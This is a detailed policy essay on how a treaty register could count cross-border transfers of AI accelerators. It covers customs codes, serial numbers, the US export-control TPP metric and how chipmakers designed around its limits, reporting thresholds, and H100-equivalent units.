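Importers should also record two countries, the one that packaged the accelerator and the one that last shipped it. Otherwise the United States might list the racks as imports from Taiwan while Mexico listed them as exports to the United States, and anyone comparing the returns would find a gap of 7,200. If the packaging country did not report, the register's secretariat could also use the two entries to estimate that country's first exports from the returns of the countries that bought from it directly.

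### Mixed equipment, spares and loose memory

Each accelerator should count as one device, whatever equipment it arrives in. A Vera Rubin superchip counts as two because it contains two GPUs; its ordinary processor does not count. A medical scanner with one qualifying accelerator counts as one, although a minimum size for reportable transfers would probably exempt it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, guidance for a tariff that began in January 2026, already works this way, applying to any chip with certain specifications and any article that contains one.

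The same guidance has a separate tariff line, free of the extra duty, for chips imported for repairs or replacements. A register could have a similar line but should still count these chips, because a spare works as well as any other chip and an importer could label new stock as spares. The register should also count faulty packages when they leave the country. If a data centre sends back 200 faulty GPUs and receives 200 replacements, its country reports 200 exports and 200 imports, and its net total stays the same. If the register left out the returns, the country would seem to have gained 200 accelerators. The register should stop counting a package only when it is destroyed, since a faulty one might be repaired.

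High-bandwidth memory is harder to classify. A stack of memory is not an accelerator, so a count of accelerators would omit it, but a country that can make compute dies may need imported memory to finish its chips. Epoch AI considers memory the main limit on Huawei's output. It estimates that foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled could go into about 510,000 of the 1.5 million units expected in 2026.

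Loose memory should therefore have its own line, in stacks and gigabytes, and not count toward the package total. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU uses eight stacks, so 80,000 stacks are enough for 10,000 such GPUs. Memory inside a package needs no entry, because a reader can work out the amount from the model name.

### Serial numbers

If Taiwan, Mexico and the United States each kept a list of serial numbers, they could confirm that their returns counted the same 7,200 packages. Inspectors could use the lists too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes visits in which inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers in a data centre against those its owner has reported to the US export-control agency.

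A matching number doesn't prove that the chip is there. Avellar and Grunewald discuss a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replicas, with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing servers during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment runs and that its stickers haven't been tampered with. Even a genuine server may no longer contain its original GPUs, so the list should include a number for each package as well as for the server.

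Together with delivery records, serial numbers can also show which company bought each chip, where it went and how fast the company is expanding. Governments already treat such information as sensitive, and the United States does not publish individual export filings, for commercial and national-security reasons. Convergence Analysis expected even American allies to object to a worldwide reporting rule under US law, partly out of concern about surveillance. A register could avoid much of this problem by leaving the lists of serial numbers with national authorities. Two governments whose totals disagreed could then compare a sample in private.

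### What customs codes can and cannot do

Customs authorities already record most cross-border shipments of goods, but the product codes that countries share are too broad to give a count of AI accelerators. These codes come from the Harmonized System, which most countries share down to the first six digits. Accelerators fall under several of the codes, each of which also covers other goods.

| Code | What it covers | AI hardware under it |
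|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | Nvidia DGX servers, compute trays, whole NVL72 racks |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Nvidia HGX boards |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Graphics cards |
| 8542.31 | Integrated circuits that work as processors | Loose accelerator packages |

De Soyres and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, used the first three codes to estimate trade in AI hardware and warned that their estimate could be too high or too low. The United States has a longer code just for GPUs, 8542.31.0040, but imports under it are far smaller than expected from TSMC's production for Nvidia. This is probably because most GPUs arrive on cards or in servers, which have other codes.

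Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under the first three codes combined, but the United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two. Item counts are no more reliable, because a single tray and a finished rack each count as one unit under 8471.50. In the Mexican case, 1,800 trays enter Mexico and 100 racks leave, with the same 7,200 GPUs inside.

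More detailed codes help only a little. For *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) had to build a classification tool around a language model to identify the ten-digit American codes connected with AI. The international list also changes slowly. Governments have accepted the successor to the 2022 edition, but it does not take effect until 2028, according to the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026).

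The American tariff guidance offers a better solution. Officials wanted to tax a narrow group of advanced chips that no existing code matched, so they added a technical test to codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. One of the two groups they defined has a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. Importers use one supplementary code for goods that meet the test and another for goods that do not. The register's administrators could ask customs authorities to do the same for qualifying accelerators and to add a box for the number of packages. Ordinary customs data would then be useful mainly for finding shipments that lacked the declaration.

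### Reporting numbers by model

A device count is useful because people can check it. Two officials who open the same server and use the same definition will both count, say, eight packages. They don't need a formula, and the result doesn't depend on the number format or on how well the software runs.

But a device count gives a weak chip the same weight as a strong one. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will ship 5.9 million accelerators and Huawei will produce 1.5 million, a ratio of about 4 to 1. In H100-equivalents, the figures are 23 million and 880,000, or about 26 to 1. A government that relied on device counts would overestimate the computing capacity of Huawei's output, relative to Nvidia's, by a factor of more than six.

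Governments can avoid most of this problem by reporting the number of packages of each model and leaving the conversion to the secretariat. If experts later decide that the conversion was wrong, they can recalculate earlier years without asking governments for new data.

Returns have to name the specific model. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, but the 950DT's memory is two and a half times as fast, so the two need separate lines. In a country with only one large cloud company, however, a return this detailed would more or less disclose what that company had bought. The government could reasonably ask the register to delay publication by a year, provided the secretariat received the figures on time.

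## Choosing which chips qualify: export-control performance metrics

If governments report packages by model, someone has to decide which models to list. The most developed test comes from American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, has since 2022 rated chips by a measure it now calls total processing performance (TPP). A register could adopt this measure without the accompanying licensing rules.

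### How to calculate TPP

The formula is in entry 3A090 of the US control list, which appears in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In one such operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Data sheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. In practice an exporter can take the speed on the data sheet and multiply it by the number of bits. For the H100, at 16 bits:

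2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

If the two numbers that a chip multiplies have different bit lengths, the longer one is used. An H100 often multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the products in a 32-bit format to limit rounding errors, but the calculation still counts as 16-bit.

If a chip supports several formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its official score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. This differs from its 16-bit score only because of rounding on the data sheet. Halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the product stays the same, and a maker can't change the score by choosing which format to advertise.

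That balance does not hold for some newer chips. Nvidia's B300 does about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 40,000, but about 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000, which is its official score. By TPP, a B300 counts as 3.8 H100s, but it is only 2.5 times as fast for a user who needs 16-bit arithmetic.

The speed must also be the one for dense calculations. Some chips can skip half the work when enough of the values are zero, and makers often publish the resulting "sparse" speed. For the H100 in 8-bit numbers, this is 3,958 trillion operations per second. An official who used it by mistake would report a TPP of 31,664 for each H100, twice the correct figure.

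For a package with several dies, the exporter adds up the TPP of all the processing units in it. According to press reports, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 390 trillion for each of its two compute dies. That gives a TPP of about 6,240 per die and 12,480 for the package. Adding up TPP by package suits a register that counts packages. The total for a whole server or shipment is called aggregate TPP.

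Calculating a chip's TPP requires the number format as well as the advertised speed. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives a speed of 120 EFLOPS (120 million trillion operations a second) for a cluster of 15,488 Huawei chips. That is about 7,750 trillion operations a second per chip, which means a TPP of 31,000 if the speed is for 4-bit numbers, 62,000 for 8-bit or 124,000 for 16-bit. The 4-bit figure is the most likely, since makers tend to advertise their highest speed.

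### Performance density and the limits in 3A090

Entry 3A090 also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and are standard in advanced chips. It excludes memory dies, as well as logic dies from older production lines, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap old silicon.

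Without a density test, a maker could split one powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them as a set. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's 814 square millimetres into eight equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,978, far below the main limit of 4,800, but the same density as the original, 19.4, so the density test would cover all eight. Cutting the H100 into ten equal chips would avoid the test, because each would have a TPP of 1,582 and the test starts at 1,600.

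The entry has two performance groups, .a and .b, and a chip can enter each in two ways.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

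Chips with a TPP under 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. These limits date from 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, changed which exports need a licence, but its summary lists no change to the limits.

Here is how six chips score, using their 16-bit speeds. The Ascend's figures are estimates.

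| Chip | Speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | .a |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 12,480 | 1,330 | 9.4 | .a |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 330 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | .a |
| Nvidia L40 | 181 | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | .b |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |
| Nvidia L4 | 121 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | .a |

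The RTX 4090 is in the stricter group even though Nvidia sells it to gamers, because the exemption for consumer chips covers only those with a total processing performance below 4,800. Exporters can use a lighter procedure for consumer cards above that limit.

In the last two rows, the H20 is faster than the L4 and has much better memory, yet the L4 falls in the stricter group and the H20 in neither, because the L4 packs its performance into a die about a third of the size. This makes some sense in a rule meant to stop makers from splitting up large chips, but in a register it would lead governments to report the L4 and omit the more powerful H20.

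### How chipmakers designed around the limits

Nvidia designed the H20 so that it falls in neither group. This was at least the third time the company had adapted a data-centre chip to the American limits for sale in China.

The first limits came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered a chip only if it had a score of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as today's TPP, and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600. Nvidia then made the A800, which had the same score but links of 400. It similarly adapted the H100 into the H800, cutting the links from 900 to 400 and leaving the TPP unchanged.

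In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with groups .a and .b. Slower links no longer kept a chip outside the controls, and TPP alone placed both the A800 and H800 in group .a. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), described the package as closing loopholes.

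Nvidia's next three data-centre chips for China fell outside the controlled ranges in the new table. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just under the limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was under 3.2. The L20, a smaller chip, was also under both limits, with a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14. The L2's density of 5.3 would have put it in group .b, but its TPP of 1,544 was below 1,600, where the tests start. Nvidia also made a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

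For the H20, Nvidia took silicon of the H100's size and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. The unused area still counted as die area, which lowered the chip's performance density. On a die of 400 square millimetres, the same performance would have had a density of exactly 5.92 and put the chip in group .a. The test did not cover memory or link bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100 (4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350) and kept the full 900-gigabyte-a-second links.

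In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government set this requirement in a notice to the company and left the published limits in 3A090 unchanged, so anyone who checked the H20 against those limits would have wrongly concluded that it was not restricted.

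Each redesigned chip kept as much capability as possible in areas that the test in force at the time did not measure. A register gives companies less reason to do this, because a reported chip can still be sold. But a buyer who wants to keep a build-up quiet might prefer a chip just under the reporting threshold, and a register will also have to deal with chips already designed to fit American rules.

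### Rules that add memory bandwidth

Two US measures from January 2026 use both TPP and memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some exports to China that the bureau would previously have been expected to refuse. To be eligible, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of memory, and the total includes the high-bandwidth stacks inside a package and the separate memory chips on a graphics card.

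The other measure is a 25 per cent tariff on some chips imported into the United States. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) defines two groups of chips. The first, which US customs guidance also describes, has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500. The second has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips the tariff covers.

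| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits for China | Within a tariff group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,912 | 5,300 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

TPP alone doesn't distinguish an H100 from an H200, or an MI300X from an MI325X, because the chips in each pair have the same arithmetic performance and differ in memory. Officials also seem to have chosen the figures to fit particular products. The MI325X is only 88 points under the China limit of 21,000, and the tariff groups cover narrow ranges around known chips. The much faster B200 incurs no extra duty because it falls outside both ranges. A register needs a minimum with no maximum, so it can use the same definition of bandwidth but not these ranges.

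The China rule separates the bandwidth between a chip and its memory from the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", which is the total rate in both directions over all its other connections, except those to chips in the same package. An exporter that leaves a link to memory out of one total has to include it in the other, so a maker can't hide fast memory by calling it a network connection.

A test based only on DRAM bandwidth would miss some accelerators, because they keep their data in memory on the processor die instead of in DRAM. The first chip from the American company Groq had a TPP of about 6,000 but no DRAM, so its DRAM bandwidth was zero.

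*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s to reach China under the new policy arrived in August 2026. The United States allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to about 100,000 each, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. A return based on licences could therefore record up to about 200,000 H200s as transfers to China, even though most of them went to other countries.

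### What a register could reuse

TPP's main advantage is that two officials with the same data sheet will get the same answer. The formula is public and takes one multiplication, and they don't need access to the chip. MLPerf, the set of speed tests that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest as a basis, is a better guide to how a chip performs in practice, but the results depend partly on software and on how much effort the tester puts in. That is awkward for a legal definition, because better software could move a chip across the limit without any change to the hardware.

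Exporters already calculate TPP. To sell chips to China under the January 2026 policy, they must state a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any changes to the model's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must check a sample from every shipment. A 2025 rule, since rescinded but reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required similar figures from exporters who used the lighter procedure for gaming cards. Some data-centre operators now need TPP too, because the November 2026 rule applies a limit of 12 million to the chips that serve certain foreign companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

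One objection is that a single government wrote the metric and can change it. The United States replaced its formula for rating whole computers in 2006 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006) and rewrote its chip limits a year after introducing them. If a register simply referred to "chips in 3A090", the United States could immediately change every other country's reporting duties by amending its own rule.

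The register can avoid this by copying the formula into its own text, as the American tariff does. The tariff's annex repeats the whole definition of TPP, including the worked example, instead of referring to the export-control entry, so a later change to 3A090 would not affect the duty. Members of a register could amend their version only by agreement. Copying won't remove the political objection that the measure is American. But a government under American controls has much more reason to object to the limits than to the formula, since "speed times bits" is ordinary arithmetic and negotiators could give it another name.

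The limits suit a licensing system, in which chips just below them are legal to sell, but they fit a register badly because it would miss transfers of those chips. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025. The H20 was then the main American accelerator on sale in China, but a register with a minimum TPP of 2,400 would have recorded none of those sales.

TPP also leaves out memory and links. This matters most when people run models, as opposed to training them. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a language model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory. If the model has 70 billion parameters in 8-bit numbers, that is 70 gigabytes per token, and memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on the speed for one user:

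H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69 tokens a second

The H20 outperforms the H100 here, although its TPP is 15 per cent of the H100's. The H100 outperforms the H20 when serving many users at once, because it can then do many calculations each time it reads the parameters. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026, Epoch AI) compares chips for this kind of work by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

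These omissions would be serious if a register recorded only TPP, but they matter less if TPP is used only to decide which models go on the list. The secretariat can then publish each model's memory capacity, memory bandwidth and link speed next to its TPP, and governments need not report them.

Performance density is not worth copying. It measures nothing about what a chip can do that TPP doesn't already measure, and it can rank a weaker chip above a stronger one. It also requires the die area, which makers often don't publish. A lower minimum TPP would be a simpler way to catch most designs split into smaller chips.

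### A lower threshold than for a licence

Reporting a chip sale is much less of a burden on a government and its exporters than blocking it, so a register can set a lower performance threshold than a licensing system can. But lowering the threshold soon brings in consumer hardware.

| Minimum TPP | Data-centre chips that come in | Consumer hardware that comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | H100, A100, Ascend 910C | RTX 4090, RTX 5090 |
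| 2,400 | L40 | RTX 4080, RTX 5080 |
| 1,600 | H20, L20, L4, V100 | RTX 4070, RTX 5070 |
| 64 | Nearly all the rest | Most new laptops and many phones |

Each row adds to the one above it. The last row comes from a lower tier of the US control list, which originally began at 8 trillion operations a second, or a TPP of 64 for 8-bit operations (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). That tier carried much lighter restrictions, so covering so many chips did little harm. A register with the same threshold would have to count ordinary laptops, since Microsoft requires at least 40 trillion operations a second for its "Copilot+" label.

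The lowest useful threshold is probably 1,600, which would cover the H20 but also mid-range gaming cards. Suppose a country imports 20,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s and 500,000 RTX 4070s in a year. At a threshold of 4,800, it reports 20,000 chips. A threshold of 2,400 gives the same total, because the H20 falls 32 points short. At 1,600, the country reports 550,000 chips, of which 91 per cent are gaming cards.

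Two categories would deal with this better than one number. The first, main category would cover every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever its purpose, with a separate line for models that their makers sell for gaming or desktop work. The second would cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but less than 4,800, and only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres or their memory bandwidth is at least 2,000 gigabytes a second. In the example, the country would report 20,000 chips in the first category and 30,000 in the second, and no RTX 4070s.

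The bandwidth condition is included because makers can easily change how they market a chip. A maker could relabel the H20 as a workstation chip, but its memory bandwidth would still be 4,000 gigabytes per second. Gaming cards have slower memory, and even the RTX 5090 reaches only 1,792 gigabytes per second. That gap may close, so the threshold of 2,000 gigabytes per second would need regular review.

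Some useful chips, such as the L2, would still fall below the threshold. Ten L2s have almost the same combined TPP as one H100, but they would be a poor substitute because each has slow memory and the buyer would have to connect ten cards to do the work of one. Lowering the threshold to 1,500 would include the L2, but the main effect would be that designers keep future chips just below 1,500.

### Chips and parts without a published speed

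Calculating TPP requires a data sheet, which companies that design chips for their own use may not publish. A factory that exports loose dies may not know how fast the finished chip will be.

Under the American control 3A090, a factory or packaging company that exports certain advanced logic chips must assume that they are data-centre chips in group .a unless it has evidence to the contrary. That evidence can be a data sheet from an approved designer, or a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package, if a packager that meets the rule's conditions vouches for it. The factory can estimate the count by multiplying the die area by the transistor density its process allows. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die reaches the limit at 300 square millimetres. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed these options, depending on where the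 chip's designer or its parent company is based.

A register could use a simpler version, in which any accelerator without a published speed qualifies until its designer gives the secretariat a figure, in confidence if necessary. Loose dies, which are reported on their own line, could qualify by transistor count. This measure is crude, since a large processor for ordinary servers can also have more than 30 billion transistors, but the manufacturer knows the die area and the process even when it knows nothing else about the chip.

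The register also needs a test for memory shipped separately from processors. 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of stack area. A stack of the H100's generation can deliver about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 per square millimetre, so it would exceed the limit even if the area estimate were somewhat off.

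## Adding up different chips: total performance and H100-equivalents

An expert can learn a lot from a return that lists forty chip models, but most readers want a single total, so the register's secretariat has to choose a unit for it. The choice can reverse a comparison. If one country imports 10,000 of Nvidia's B300s and its neighbour imports 50,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, the neighbour has imported more chips but less total computing performance.

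| Unit | 10,000 B300s | 50,000 H20s | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 10,000 | 50,000 | H20s, by 5 times |
| 16-bit speed (10¹⁸ operations/s) | 25 | 7.4 | B300s, by 3.4 times |
| H100-equivalents, by 8-bit speed | 25,300 | 7,500 | B300s, by 3.4 times |
| Aggregate TPP | 600 million | 118 million | B300s, by 5.1 times |
| Money | $430 million | $570 million | H20s, by 1.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 80,000 | 200,000 | H20s, by 2.5 times |

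The money row assumes $43,000 for a B300 and $11,400 for an H20, roughly the middle of the 2025 price ranges in *Methodology*, Epoch AI's explanation of its chip sales estimates. The B300 here is the version in Nvidia's GB300 racks. According to Epoch AI, its rated speed is about 10 per cent higher than the standalone chip's, so a register's model list would need an entry for each.

FLOP/s at a stated number format is the simplest of these units because it is just the sum of all the chips' speeds. Dividing that sum by the speed of one H100 gives H100-equivalents, so the two units rank countries in the same order if they use the same format. Aggregate TPP uses each chip's highest score in any format, so the B300's unusually high 4-bit speed increases its lead.

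### Two definitions of an H100-equivalent

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 SXM, the version for large servers. The draft gives this capacity as a 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations a second) and as a TPP of 15,824. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card that runs at about 756 TFLOP/s, so an H100 of that type counts as only about 0.76 H100-equivalents.

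The two halves of the definition give the same result for an H100, since 989 × 16 = 15,824, but they can differ for other chips. A B300 is about 2.5 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and 3.8 by its official TPP. The draft does not specify which figure to use, or which number format to use for the TPP of a chip that supports several. A government that wanted its imports to look small could count each B300 as 2.5 and still comply with the text.

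The number 15,824 appears twice in the draft, with different units. It is the TPP of one H100 (989 TFLOP/s multiplied by 16 bits) and the combined speed, in TFLOP/s, of sixteen H100s, the number of chips that the draft uses to define a large cluster. The figures match only because the bit length and the number of chips both happen to be 16. The TPP of sixteen H100s is 253,184. An official who finds "capacity: 15,824" in a return, with no unit, cannot tell whether it refers to one chip or sixteen, so the reporting form should print the unit beside every box.

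Epoch AI, whose estimates of the world's AI hardware are probably the most widely used, has a different definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses peak 8-bit speed for dense calculations:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × 8-bit speed of one chip ÷ 8-bit speed of an H100

Google's TPU7x does about 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion, so a million TPU7x chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It counts 8-bit operations because 8-bit formats are now common both for running models and for training them at major labs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study whose data Epoch AI publishes, counted 16-bit operations instead.

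Most chips, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their H100-equivalent count is the same in either format. One exception is Google's older TPU v4, which does 275 trillion operations a second in both. It counts as 0.28 H100-equivalents under the draft treaty's 16-bit figure and 0.14 under Epoch AI's 8-bit figure.

Neither definition helps if the chip's speed is in doubt. For the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, Epoch AI found published figures of 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a TPP of 4,493. These are inconsistent, because the first implies a TPP of 4,096 and the second 5,520. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure, which makes each chip 0.26 H100-equivalents, but warns that the evidence is uncertain. The 16-bit figure would make each chip 0.35. Cambricon sold roughly 110,000 units in 2025, so the total is either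 28,500 or 38,500 H100-equivalents, a larger gap than most disputes over units would produce.

### Four chips, five answers

The next table shows how many H100s each chip is worth on five measures. Of these chips and the H100, only the B300 has a faster mode for 4-bit numbers, so the 4-bit column uses 8-bit speeds for the others.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Highest TPP | Memory bandwidth |
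|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Google TPU7x | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the Ascend, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes it is about twice the 16-bit speed.

The TPU7x is worth a little over two H100s by any of the measures. The B300 is worth between 2.4 and 7.6 H100s, depending on the measure, and the H20's value by bandwidth is eight times its value by speed. The range is even wider when the B300 is compared directly with the H20. One B300 equals 17 H20s by 8-bit speed and 51 by 4-bit speed, but only two by memory bandwidth.

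### Arithmetic, memory and the work a chip does

These measures diverge because training a model and running it (inference) put different demands on a chip. Inference has two stages, prefill, in which the chip processes the user's prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer one token at a time. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, engineers at the cloud company DigitalOcean, write that good performance depends on using the chip's arithmetic capacity fully during prefill and its memory bandwidth efficiently during decode.

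Whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic limits a chip depends on how often it can reuse each number it fetches. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. In 8-bit format, each parameter takes up one byte, so during decode for a single user the chip does about two operations per byte it reads. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 590 operations per byte, so its arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. During prefill, the chip can use each parameter for every token of the prompt at once. A 2,000-token prompt therefore needs about 4,000 operations per byte, and arithmetic becomes the limit.

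Serving many users together also raises the number of operations per byte. An H100 must serve about 295 users at once before arithmetic limits its decoding speed, whereas an H20, with far less arithmetic and slightly faster memory, needs only 37. Both figures ignore the cached data for each conversation, which also uses bandwidth. Most training resembles prefill, because the chip processes large batches of text at once. The H20 can therefore be poor for training but good for running a chatbot.

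Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of memory. By any measure of operations per second, an H200 is worth exactly one H100. Yet Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture-capital firm, reports that it produces up to 1.9 times as much output with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This best-case gain exceeds the 43 per cent increase in memory bandwidth, probably because the H200 also has more memory capacity. In 8-bit format, the model leaves 10 gigabytes for users' conversations on an H100 and 71 on an H200.

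Memory capacity can also determine whether a server can run a model. Wing's example is the largest Llama 3.1 model, which needs about 1,053 gigabytes in 16-bit format. A server with eight H200s can hold it, but one with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so its owner must compress the model or spread it over a second server. Both servers would count as eight H100-equivalents in a register.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

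All these figures are peaks from data sheets, and no chip runs at its peak for long. For this reason, Epoch AI calls its own measure an imperfect proxy. If one company runs 10,000 H100s at 45 per cent of peak speed and another runs the same number at 30 per cent, the first does 50 per cent more work.

Measured speeds would be more realistic, and several groups now publish them. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, tests hundreds of chips every night because software updates that improve their performance can arrive days apart, quickly making a one-off test outdated. It has since added tests that imitate the traffic from AI agents writing code, and runs them on more than 1,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models and hardware, measures how many such agents a system can serve at once per megawatt. Epoch AI instead estimated the capacity of all the world's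 GB200 and GB300 chips by calculating how well they could run one model, Kimi K2.6.

Buyers need this information, but it would have the same weakness as MLPerf if used as the unit for a treaty register, because the results depend on software. An importer can improve its software long after the chips arrive, and customs returns would not record the gain. If the register used the speed measured in the year of import, an H100 that arrived in 2023 would count for less than an identical one that arrived in 2026. Peak speed overstates the performance of every chip, and of some more than others, but it does not change when software improves.

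### Two growth rates

Epoch AI published two estimates in autumn 2026 that could give readers very different impressions of how fast AI hardware is growing. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

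The 2.5-fold figure measures growth in a flow, the capacity sold in one quarter compared with the same quarter a year earlier. The 4.6-fold figure measures growth in a stock, the capacity of all the chips sold so far. A flow and a stock can grow at different rates even in the same unit. If a country imports 100,000 H100-equivalents in one year, 250,000 in the next and 625,000 in the third, its annual imports grow 2.5-fold each time. Its stock grows 3.5-fold, from 100,000 to 350,000, and then 2.8-fold, to 975,000.

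However, most of the difference between Epoch AI's estimates comes from the unit. Li also measured the stock by 8-bit speed and found that it had grown 2.6-fold, close to the growth in sales. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that Li built for inference, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The ratio of 4.6 to 2.6 is about 1.8, so for each 8-bit operation per second, the chips in mid-2026 could do about 80 per cent more inference than those of a year earlier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the motive for the new index is that improvements in inference can be much larger than improvements in FLOP/s.

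The 2.6-fold growth is more useful to a government that wants to know whether a rival could train a larger model, and the 4.6-fold growth is more useful to one worried about millions of AI agents. A transfer register records flows, so its yearly totals are comparable with the 2.5-fold figure. That figure was about sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales took off. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024 but thinks they may only reflect a gap between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, by July. Such a gap could also make a single year's return to the register misleading.

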